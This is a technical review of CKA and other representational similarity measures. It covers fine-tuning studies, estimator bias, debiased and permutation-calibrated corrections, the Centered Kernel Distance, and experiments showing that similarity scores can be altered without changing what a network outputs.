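Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, measured how much fine-tuning changes a real model's representations. They trained eight copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. Each copy learned to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They then averaged each sentence's vectors over either the source text or the translation, and computed linear CKA between the original model and each copy at the same layer.

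| Translation | Tokens averaged | Layers 0–11 | Layers 12–27 | Layers 28–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | source text | 0.992 | 0.957 | 0.74 |
| Into English | translation | 0.991 | 0.952 | 0.71 |
| From English | source text | 0.988 | 0.938 | 0.69 |
| From English | translation | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.64 |

Under the simple formula, these scores correspond to changes of about 10% in the early layers, 20% to 30% in the middle layers and 60% to 75% in the late layers.

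The fine-tuned copies resembled one another more than they resembled the original. For translation into English, with vectors averaged over the source text, two copies had a CKA of 0.88 in the late layers, compared with 0.74 between a copy and the original. If the copies had changed in unrelated ways, the formula would give two copies a CKA of $0.74^2$, or about 0.55. So training on different languages seems to have changed the copies in largely similar ways.

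The choice of tokens can affect the score more than anything else. Four of the copies translate from English, each into a different language. In the last layer, the English-to-Hindi copy had an average CKA of 0.95 with the other three when Gain and colleagues averaged over the English source text, but only 0.25 when they averaged over the translation.

The averages for the late layers call for some caution. For translation from English, scores over the translated text average 0.91 in layer 34, 0.86 in layer 35 and 0.21 in layer 36. For the average over layers 28 to 36 to be 0.64, layers 28 to 33 would have to average about 0.63, well below both the middle layers and layer 34.

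The copies had high similarity scores in most layers, but they weren't interchangeable. Gain and colleagues merged the four copies that translate from English by combining their weights. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, the best merged model scored 9.9 for Hindi, compared with 29.2 for the copy trained on Hindi.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They also found that the geometry of the activations changed most near the output, in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Those layers didn't necessarily contain the components that mattered most for the task, so a low similarity score shows where fine-tuning changed the activations but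 doesn't identify the layers that matter most.

### Cut-offs near one

Researchers sometimes count a layer as changed when its CKA score falls below a cut-off. Gain and colleagues' figures show how much the result depends on the cut-off. At 0.90, only the late layers counted as changed after fine-tuning. At 0.95, the middle layers also counted, but only in the models that translate from English. At 0.99, the middle layers counted in all the models, and the early layers counted in those that translate from English. In the simple formula, raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the smallest change that counts from 33% to 10%.

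Usama and Chang tested several cut-offs directly. They compared one model's activations with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's text), rather than studying fine-tuning. For each of 14 models, they calculated the average share of layers that 20 different prompts changed.

| Cut-off | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 54.5% |
| 0.95 | 3.6% | 68.8% |
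| 0.99 | 10.3% | 81.8% |

With a cut-off of 0.90, system prompts could seem to leave some models unchanged, but with a cut-off of 0.99 they change at least a tenth of the layers in every model. The ranking of the models hardly depends on the cut-off, since the ranking at 0.95 has a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the ranking at every other value tested. A cut-off is therefore safer for comparing models than for deciding whether a given model has changed.

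Usama and Chang chose a cut-off of 0.95 by measuring noise. Under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say 0.95 is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but their figures give about 16. A cut-off of 0.98 would also be far beyond noise, at nearly six standard deviations below the average, so the measurement doesn't single out one cut-off. Even scores above 0.98 can reflect quite different changes. In the simple formula, a CKA of 0.999 corresponds to a change of 3% and a CKA of 0.99 to 10%.

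## How does a score change with the number of inputs and the size of the model?

Two unrelated representations don't usually have a linear CKA of zero. If each has effective dimension $D$ and we compare them on $n$ inputs, standard CKA comes out at about

$$\frac{D}{n+D} .$$

For two networks with 4,096 equally large directions, the score falls from 0.80 at 1,000 inputs to 0.29 at 10,000 and 0.04 at 100,000, although neither network has changed. This is estimator drift, and the width of the layers and the number of layers searched can also cause it.

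### Comparing an input with itself

The formula follows from the entries of the two Gram matrices. Suppose each network scatters the inputs at random along its principal directions, and the two networks have the same variances but unrelated arrangements. Let $T$ be the sum of the variances and $S$ the sum of their squares, so that $D = T^2/S$. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the squared length of one input's representation, which is about $T$. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different inputs' representations, which averages zero and has a mean square of $S$.

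Each Gram matrix has $n$ diagonal entries and roughly $n^2$ others, so its squared entries sum to about $nT^2 + n^2S$. When we multiply the two matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, because inputs that lie close together in one network are no more likely to do so in the other. The diagonal products can't cancel, since squared lengths are always positive. They sum to about $nT^2$, which gives

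$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nT^2}{nT^2 + n^2S} = \frac{D}{n+D} .$$

The whole score comes from comparing each input with itself, so it doesn't measure how the networks arrange different inputs. The formula also gives the 0.33 mentioned earlier for unrelated 40 × 20 random matrices.

If the two effective dimensions differ, the chance score is the geometric mean of $D_X/(n+D_X)$ and $D_Y/(n+D_Y)$. For widths of 768 and 4,096 and 1,000 sentences, the chance score is 0.59 if all directions hold equal variance. Variance is uneven in real layers, which lowers the chance score. Li and Subramani found that 240 directions hold half the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so its effective dimension can't be more than 960. Two unrelated layers like this would score at most 0.49 on 1,000 inputs.

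Self-comparisons also inflate the score of networks that do have something in common. Let $t$ be the true CKA (the value with unlimited inputs), and let $c = D/(n+D)$ be the chance score. The same calculation then gives a score of about $c + (1-c)\,t$. With $D$ = 4,096, the scores are as follows.

| Inputs | Unrelated networks | True CKA 0.25 | True CKA 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
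| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

At 1,000 inputs, the scores of networks with nothing in common and networks with a true CKA of 0.50 differ by only 0.10. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two networks share a random signal, however weak, CKA tends to 1 as their width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. Random points in very many dimensions are all almost equally far apart, so any two such networks seem to arrange the inputs in the same way.

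### Random numbers and brain recordings

The bias is largest when a study has few inputs and many features, which is common in neuroscience. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices with the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while a debiased version stayed near zero. The formula gives a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. CKA would approach 1 only if the number of columns grew in both matrices.

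The same study compared two image networks with the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs. It also shuffled the recordings, so that the brain response to one photograph was paired with the network's activations for another. With fMRI brain scans for 720 photographs, standard CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was about zero after shuffling and slightly positive for the correct order. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, standard CKA was as high for the shuffled data as for the correct order, and debiased CKA showed no alignment.

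The size of a brain region can also inflate its similarity score. The scans covered an average of 997 points in the primary visual cortex and 112 in a face-selective area of the left hemisphere. If the points all varied independently, the formula would give the larger region about twice the chance score of the smaller one against the same network layer. With debiased CKA, the study recovered a pattern from earlier work, in which early visual regions resemble a network's early layers and later regions resemble its later layers.

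Pure random numbers scored higher than shuffled recordings of the same size. The study suggests that standard CKA responds to some general structure of brain activity. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that neighbouring points in the brain tend to respond alike, so real recordings have a smaller effective dimension than random numbers and therefore a lower chance score.

### Removing the self-comparisons

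The correction in debiased CKA comes from research on choosing which features of a dataset best predict a label. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, needed an accurate estimate of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For linear kernels, this is the numerator of CKA, averaged over pairs of inputs. They set the diagonals of both uncentred Gram matrices to zero, which gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and computed

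$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\langle \tilde K, \tilde L\rangle + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \tilde L\, \mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term sums the products for pairs of different inputs, and the other two replace centring. Ordinary centring subtracts averages that include each input's comparison with itself, so deleting the diagonal first and then centring as usual would not fully remove the bias. The formula is equivalent to an average over all sets of four different inputs. Song and colleagues prove that its expected value is the true HSIC at any sample size, provided that the paired rows are independent draws from one distribution.

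Debiased CKA uses this estimate three times, once in the numerator and once for each network in the denominator. Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their original paper. With debiased CKA, unrelated networks score about zero on average, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

The condition that rows are independent often fails for language models, because tokens from the same text tend to have similar activations. Suppose we take 1,000 rows from 100 texts, and each text contributes ten almost identical rows in both networks. Suppose also that the networks arrange the texts in unrelated ways, with an effective dimension of 100. Deleting the diagonal removes each row's comparison with itself but leaves its comparisons with nine near-copies. Debiased CKA is then about 0.48 instead of zero, close to the 0.50 that standard CKA gives for 100 independent inputs.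 Using one row per text avoids this problem.

### When the features are a sample too

A neuroscientist records a few hundred neurons out of millions, and would like to know how similar two whole brain regions are. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is too low in this situation. Its denominator compares each network with itself, so it includes comparisons of a neuron with itself, which are large and positive. The numerator compares neurons from two different regions and has no such terms. If each neuron's activity has the same variance and the estimates of HSIC are accurate, debiased CKA comes out at about

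$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{D_X - 1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1 + \frac{D_Y - 1}{Q_Y}\right)}}\, ,$$

where $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded neurons. In one of their simulations, the two populations are perfectly aligned and have effective dimension 300. With 200 neurons recorded from each, the formula gives 0.40 instead of 1.

Their correction omits every pair in which the same neuron appears twice. This makes each of the three HSIC estimates unbiased, but CKA is still slightly biased because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of the other two. Chun and colleagues show that averaging the HSIC estimates over several independent trials before dividing reduces this bias.

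The correction assumes that the recorded features are a random sample from a larger population. For a language model, researchers can record all 4,096 features of a layer, so no features are missing if the question is about that layer. If they apply the correction anyway, they are estimating how similar two much larger populations with the same kind of features would be.

A standard CKA score can be too high or too low, depending on whether the features are the whole representation or a sample from a larger population. For example, two independent tables of random numbers with $n = 1{,}000$ inputs and $D = 1{,}000$ features each score about 0.50. If the features are the whole representation, the networks are unrelated, so the true value is 0 and the score is too high. If the features are samples from two infinite populations of the same kind, both populations place all inputs equally far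 apart. Their geometries are then identical, so the true value is 1 and the score is too low. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) derives this second reading and gives the same formula for the score, $D/(n+D)$.

Gröger and colleagues tested the feature correction on artificial networks with a shared signal and independent noise in every feature. Its scores stayed near the maximum, far above those of debiased CKA, and they conclude that it doesn't address the inflation caused by width. But the noise would average out over an infinite population of features and leave only the shared signal, so a score near 1 may be the correct estimate of similarity for that population.

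### Shuffle, threshold, rescale

Each correction so far had to be derived for one particular measure. Gröger and colleagues use a method that works for any measure with a known maximum. It compares the observed score with a permutation null, which is the set of scores obtained by shuffling how the rows are paired.

1. Compute the score $s$ with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
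3. Sort the 200 shuffled scores and the original one from lowest to highest. At a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

Shuffling rows destroys only the correspondence between the networks and preserves each network's geometry, including its width and the variances of its directions.

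In the example with $D$ = 4,096 and 1,000 inputs, the shuffled scores cluster tightly around 0.80. Two networks with a true CKA of 0.25 have a raw score of 0.85, and rescaling brings it back to about 0.25. Rescaling works because the bias turns a true value $t$ into $c + (1-c)\,t$, and the threshold is almost equal to $c$.

If two networks are unrelated and their rows are interchangeable, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time, even if the shuffled scores don't follow a normal distribution. A test based on ordinary standard errors could give misleading results, because estimates of HSIC don't approach a normal distribution when the two sets of variables are independent (Freidling, Poignard and colleagues, 2021, *Post-Selection Inference with HSIC-Lasso*).

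In tests by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. To check that the method adapts to real networks of different widths, they compared image networks of several sizes within two model families, using one training method per family and the same 1,024 images throughout. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88). For CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card, because the Gram matrices need computing only once. CCA and Procrustes take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

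Like debiased CKA, the method fails when rows are not independent. In the example with 100 texts and ten near-copies of each, shuffling single rows separates the copies, so the threshold drops to about 0.05. Two unrelated networks have a raw score of 0.50 and still get a calibrated score of about 0.47. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data, for example moving whole groups of rows together. The shuffled scores would then also be about 0.50, and the calibrated score would drop to around zero.

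### Chance levels of other measures

CKA's chance score is roughly $D/n$ when the effective dimension $D$ is small compared with the number of inputs $n$. For neighbour overlap, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width of the networks. With 1,000 inputs, neighbour overlap has a chance score of 0.01 for ten neighbours, while CKA has one of 0.80 for layers with 4,096 equal directions. Researchers also choose $k$ and can keep it the same for every model, while the width depends on the model.

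Neighbour overlap at a fixed $k$ can also change with the number of inputs. Ten neighbours are 1% of 1,000 inputs but only 0.01% of 100,000, so overlap in the larger sample depends on finer distinctions. Wu and Khosla found that language models agree less about small neighbourhoods than about large ones, so we should expect overlap to fall as researchers add inputs, even when two models are similar. Shuffling doesn't correct this, because the chance score is close to zero at both sample sizes.

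Gröger and colleagues measured the chance scores of several other measures on random data:

- Procrustes rises with width, like CKA.
- Mean CCA rises until the width is about equal to the number of inputs, then falls. The fall probably comes from dividing by the width, because $n$ centred inputs allow at most $n-1$ canonical correlations above zero.
- PWCCA approaches its maximum once the width reaches the number of inputs.
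- SVCCA hardly changes with width when it keeps a fixed number of directions.
- RSA stays near zero, because correlating the two lists of distances removes their averages.

These differences can make measures disagree. If a researcher repeats a study with a wider model and the same 1,000 sentences, CKA and Procrustes scores may rise while neighbour overlap and RSA scores stay the same. Calibration brought all these scores to about zero on unrelated data. It also weakens some of the evidence that models converge as they grow.

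### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with ten layers each have 100 pairs of layers, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of 1,024 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 100. For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 is about 3.2 above it.

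Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, which reduces the effect. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit that holds anyway. For $M$ layer pairs whose chance scores have the same average $\mu$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$,

$$\text{expected best score} \;\le\; \mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}\; .$$

The limit grows slowly with $M$, and the effect can be tiny if chance scores hardly vary. In the example with 4,096 equal directions and 1,000 inputs, they vary by a few ten-thousandths, so the best of 1,024 pairs scores only about 0.001 above the average. In real models, differences between layers probably matter more. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of effective dimension 100 score 0.09, while two of effective dimension 1,000 score 0.50. A search for the highest CKA therefore tends to pick layers with many large directions, and a deeper model has more layers to choose from.

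To calibrate the maximum score across pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search for every shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recompute the full table of layer scores and keep its highest value. These highest values set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would still favor pairs that score high by chance. In their test on unrelated artificial models, the raw maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two, while the calibrated maximum stayed the same. The method also works for other summaries, such as the average of the ten best pairs.

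### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in every case when researchers sample both inputs and neurons. Suppose every neuron in one population responds to the inputs in pattern A. In a second population, each neuron follows pattern A with probability $p$, and otherwise follows an uncorrelated pattern B of the same size. The true CKA between the populations is

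$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2 - 2p + 1}}\, .$$

In a sample of $N$ neurons from the second population, the only information about $p$ is how many follow pattern A. The expected value of any formula applied to the sample is therefore a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$. CKA contains a square root and a division and isn't a polynomial in $p$, so no formula can estimate it without bias over any range of $p$. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance, which is $2 - 2\sqrt{p}$ in this example.

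The problem disappears if we measure the distance between the two centred Gram matrices without dividing by their sizes. Xiong and colleagues call this the Centered Kernel Distance (CKD):

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(X,X) + \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y),$$

after dividing each Gram matrix by the number of features. In the example with two patterns, the squared distance is $2(1-p)^2$, which is a polynomial. The estimator combines the two earlier corrections, so that no input and no feature ever appears twice in one comparison. The distance itself isn't new, but its estimation error had not been worked out for samples of both inputs and features.

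That error shrinks as both samples grow. For $n$ inputs and $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ sampled features,

$$\text{variance} \;\le\; C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac1n + \frac1{Q_X} + \frac1{Q_Y}\, .$$

Adding inputs without adding features soon stops lowering $\varepsilon$ by much. With 100 features from each network, going from 10,000 inputs to a million lowers $\varepsilon$ only from 0.0201 to 0.0200. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 features from each network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise sampling about as many features as inputs. They found the predicted pattern in random networks, trained image networks and recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. The variance of CKA did not follow such a regular pattern.

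The limit doesn't get worse as the inputs become more complex, but its constant $C$ depends on the fourth power of the activations. This isn't a problem for neurons, because they have a maximum firing rate. In a language model, one feature 1,000 times larger than each of the other 4,095 would raise the average fourth power at that token by a factor of about 240 million, making the limit too loose to be useful.

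Xiong and colleagues also object to Gröger and colleagues' method of correcting scores with an empirical zero point. They argue that the correction reduces overconfident claims of similarity but leaves the bias from sampling inputs and neurons in place. The objection is strongest for brain recordings, because shuffling rows can't show what the unrecorded neurons would have done. It is weaker for a language model whose features are all available, where the correction gives nearly the same result as debiased CKA. Xiong and colleagues recommend a permutation test, or a specialised form of resampling, for checking whether the distance is zero, because the usual estimate of its variance is unreliable in that case.

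CKD also has a drawback for comparing language models, because it depends on the overall size of the activations. Two models with identical geometry are far apart by CKD if one has much larger activations. Rescaling both models to the same size first would bring back the division that makes CKA impossible to estimate without bias. Xiong and colleagues do not propose CKD as better than other measures, and they recommend using several together.

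### Shared outliers survive the corrections

None of these corrections removes the effect of massive activations that two models have at the same tokens. This follows from the formulas. In the earlier example of ten texts with 100 tokens each, the two models share only the very large activations at the first token of every text, yet standard CKA is 0.99998.

Debiased CKA deletes each token's comparison with itself. But the ten first tokens also have large inner products with one another, so both Gram matrices still have 90 large off-diagonal entries in the same places. These entries are enough to keep the score at 0.99998.

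Shuffling single tokens doesn't help either. Most shuffles pair no large token in one model with a large token in the other, so their scores are almost zero. About one shuffle in ten produces at least one such pair, which puts the threshold at about 0.008. The original score is far above that, and the calibrated score is again 0.99998. Calibration removes only agreement that would occur between randomly paired rows, and here the rows agree because the same ten tokens are large in both models.

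The correction for sampled features can even raise the score. It removes each feature's comparison with itself from the denominator, and these comparisons make up much of the denominator when a few features contain nearly all of the variance. If the large activation is spread evenly over four features in each model, the denominator shrinks by a quarter and the score becomes 1.33. The correction's main assumption, that the features are a random sample from a larger population, does not hold here.

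A restricted shuffle can remove the effect in this example. If we shuffle whole texts and keep each token at its position, first tokens are always paired with first tokens. The shuffled scores are then also about 0.99998, and the calibrated score is likely to be zero. A restricted shuffle also works for the earlier example with ten topics, where CKA was 0.91 although the models agreed only on the topics. Shuffling sentences within each topic keeps that agreement in the shuffled scores, so the calibrated score measures only what else the models share. But a researcher has to know which positions or topics to hold fixed.

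## Can a score be changed without changing what the network does?

Anyone who can edit a network's weights can change its similarity scores without changing its outputs. One way is to duplicate features, as in Yamins and Nayebi's counterexample.

A similar edit works inside the feed-forward blocks of most current language models. Each neuron there multiplies two weighted sums, only one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. If we multiply the weights of the other sum by 100 and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by 100, the model's outputs stay the same, but the neuron's variance grows 10,000-fold. That may be enough for the neuron to dominate a CKA score computed from the activations in that block.

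### Moving one input or a group of inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a more general result. Take a centred activation matrix and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

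$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\text{average of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}\, ,$$

where $m$ is the original average of the inputs that stay, $d$ is the effective dimension of the original, and the average in the denominator is over all inputs.

The formula follows from how CKA weights variance. A large shift accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy, so the copy's Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which inputs moved. CKA then measures how much of the original's variance separates the inputs that moved from those that stayed. If the two groups have the same average in the original, the limit is zero.

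The theorem covers every group, but CKA doesn't always fall. In the ten-direction example, the largest direction already divides the inputs into two halves. Pushing these halves further apart leaves CKA at 0.9995, while separating two randomly chosen halves lowers it to about 0.001.

If only one typical input moves, the limit is about $\sqrt{d}/n$ for $n$ inputs. The table shows how far that input has to move, in a direction no other input uses, when 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over 100 directions.

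| Distance moved, relative to a typical input's length | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.9999 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.9999 |

Shifting a representation from $x$ to $x + cv$ has no effect on the outputs if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to $v$. Classes can also stay linearly separable. A linear classifier decides between two classes by comparing $\langle w, x\rangle$ with a threshold. If $v$ is orthogonal to $w$, then $\langle w, x + cv\rangle = \langle w, x\rangle$, so every input stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. In the residual stream of a language model, a large shift is harder to make without changing the outputs. The normalisation step before each block rescales the whole vector, so the shift would shrink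 everything else in it unless other weights compensated.

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. CKA soon fell below 0.2; the formula gives a limit of 0.11 for this arrangement. CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell, unless the kernel was very narrow. With a kernel that narrow, nearly every pair of points counts as unrelated, so almost any two arrangements would score high.

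The shift doesn't fully preserve the local geometry, although they say it does. Two points in the same cube are typically about 13 units apart, while the centres of the cubes start only 1.1 units apart. Some of a point's nearest neighbours are therefore in the other cube at first, and the shift moves them too far away to remain among its nearest neighbours.

The second test used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In its last hidden layer, a linear classifier could separate the classes with about 91% accuracy. Davari and colleagues moved the representations of one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to move much further.

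### Networks trained to show a chosen pattern

Davari and colleagues also retrained whole networks to change their CKA maps, which are tables of the CKA between every pair of layers in one network. One part of the training loss penalised outputs that differed from the original network's, and the other penalised differences between the CKA map and a chosen target. Whenever accuracy fell too far, the procedure reduced the weight of the CKA part.

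The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, for three targets.

| Target | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, Gaussian CKA | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| All layers similar | 85.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

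Making the layers score as similar lowered performance by at most half a percentage point. Making them score as dissimilar sometimes lowered it more, by 3.5 points in the transformer and by 4.2 points in the convolutional network with a narrower Gaussian kernel.

The target map could be almost any pattern. Davari and colleagues trained networks whose layer-similarity maps looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, with accuracies from 85.3% to 85.7%. They also trained three wide ResNet-34 networks to produce the map of a narrow one, which removed the blocks of similar layers that other researchers had considered characteristic of wide networks. Two of the three lost about half a percentage point of accuracy, and the third gained 0.4 points.

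The new maps also appeared on inputs very different from the training data. On microscope images of lymph nodes, the wide networks still resembled the narrow one. Accuracy on distorted photographs also hardly changed, averaging 66.0% for the original convolutional network and between 65.5% and 66.0% for the three altered versions.

The loss didn't specify how to reach the target map. In the network trained to make all its layers similar, the representations of a set of images from one class had moved far away from the rest, much as in the theorem. This kind of change can raise scores as well as lower them, because layers score as similar when the same few inputs dominate all of them.

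These maps compare layers within one network, so the experiment doesn't directly show that two separate networks can be given any chosen score. It also measures accuracy, and equally accurate networks can make different mistakes, although the first part of the loss discourages this.

### Raising a score by optimisation

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) raised similarity scores without using a network. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to brain recordings from monkeys. As the score rose, they tested whether a linear classifier could recover task information, such as which way a monkey was reaching, from the adjusted data.

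In one of the five datasets, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. CKA came close to 1 on this dataset, but the classifier recovered the task less accurately than it did from the real recordings. A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that the data contain the information a researcher cares about.

The score at which most of the task information was present depended on the measure and the dataset. In one dataset, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. For an angle-based version of Procrustes, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another.

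Variance weighting explains much of this. In a simplified dataset with two principal directions, optimising CKA reproduced the larger direction first and the smaller one only when the score was already high, while optimising Procrustes reproduced the smaller one much earlier. Cloos and colleagues also optimised two measures together on one dataset and found that a high Procrustes score forced a high CKA, but not the reverse. The earlier example with 400 shared directions shows that this isn't a general rule.

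Training can also raise a score on the training data without improving agreement on new data. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) trained networks to use electrical activity at the scalp to recognise which movement a person was imagining. They added a loss term that rewarded high CKA between different people's representations, and CKA rose on the training batches.

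People's agreement on which imagined movements were similar, measured with RSA on held-out data, averaged 0.153 without the CKA term and 0.135 at its highest weight. Accuracy went from 24.8% to 23.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that agreement didn't improve. Part of the contrast may also come from using CKA in training and RSA in testing.

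Notaro and colleagues estimated the highest agreement that the reliability of the data would allow. This ceiling fell by 0.074, more than the actual agreement did, so the gap between them shrank by 0.057 even though agreement had not improved. They also construct a single smooth transformation that gives perfect agreement on a finite sample when applied to everyone's data. Perfect agreement on the inputs used for fitting can therefore be poor evidence of agreement on new ones.

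### A language model trained to differ from earlier ones

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to lower CKA between language models. He trained small transformers one after another on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories. Each new model's loss included its CKA with a randomly chosen earlier model. He wanted the models to learn different things, so that averaging their predictions would work better than averaging those of models that differed only in their random seed.

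The CKA between the models' activations fell, but the CKA between their gradients stayed high. Gradients measure how the prediction error would respond to small changes in the network, so the models still responded to such changes in similar ways. On Simple English Wikipedia, which the models hadn't trained on, the averaged predictions had an error of 7.69, compared with 7.68 for models trained without the CKA term. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

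Yunis concludes that the models' CKA fell without their outputs really changing. The gradients and the combined error support this, although counting how often two models predict the same next word would be a more direct test.

He first suspected the way he computed CKA. Each batch had only 64 texts, with 196,608 numbers for each text, which might have made the score easy to lower. But averaging over tokens, giving each token its own row and projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions all gave errors between 7.69 and 7.72.

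The same approach worked on image classifiers, where the CKA between gradients also changed. A linear classifier trained on the combined activations reached 35.7% accuracy on a new set of images, up from 29.8% without the CKA term. A lower CKA came with a useful difference between the image networks but not between the language models. Yunis suggests that language modelling uses more of a network's capacity and leaves less room for different solutions, but he didn't test this explanation.

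### What activations leave out

Two models can also have identical activations and different outputs. Suppose we copy a language model and swap the output weights for the words "yes" and "no" in the copy. All activations before the output are the same in both models, so CKA is 1, but the copy outputs "no" wherever the original outputs "yes".

Applying the same measure to the outputs wouldn't reveal the exchange, because the exchange only reorders the output features. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out that any measure ignoring feature order treats two outputs as equivalent even if they give 100% probability to different classes.

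Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related limit on what activations can reveal about training. The last layer of a language model multiplies an activation vector $a$ by a matrix of output weights. Training changes these weights according to both $a$ and an error vector $e$, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. To compare the changes that two tasks would cause, Sweeney uses Fisher alignment, a cosine whose numerator is

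$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top a')^2\,(e^\top e')^2\big].$$

Here $a$ and $e$ come from an example of the first task, and $a'$ and $e'$ from an example of the second. A measure that uses only activations cannot include the second factor.

For example, one task might label film reviews "good" or "bad", and another might label them "long" or "short". If each task allows only its own two words, its errors are zero for the other task's words, so $e^\top e'$ is always zero. The Fisher alignment is then 0 even if the activations are identical and CKA is 1. The two tasks would change completely different output weights. Sweeney concludes that no function of CKA can determine Fisher alignment, and proves that the same is true of every other measure based only on activations.

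He also tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same prompts for every task and changing only the words that stood for the labels, so the activations were identical across tasks. He then tried to predict which task would be best to train on before switching to another. Predictions from activation-based measures were correct 20% of the time, the same as guessing, while those from an estimate of Fisher alignment were correct 66.7% of the time.

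The proof concerns only the output weights, and it covers tasks that share the layers below the output and have the same possible outputs. Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is useless for predicting the effects of training. Activation-based measures were competitive with Fisher alignment in a comparison of 100 domains, where the texts themselves differed.

### Are these cases too artificial?

One objection is that nobody trains a network to produce a CKA map of a chosen shape in practice. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications, and say they don't want to cast doubt on CKA as a measure or on research that uses it. A constructed example proves that a score can mislead, but not how often this happens. Benchmarks that compare scores with behaviour are better evidence on that question.

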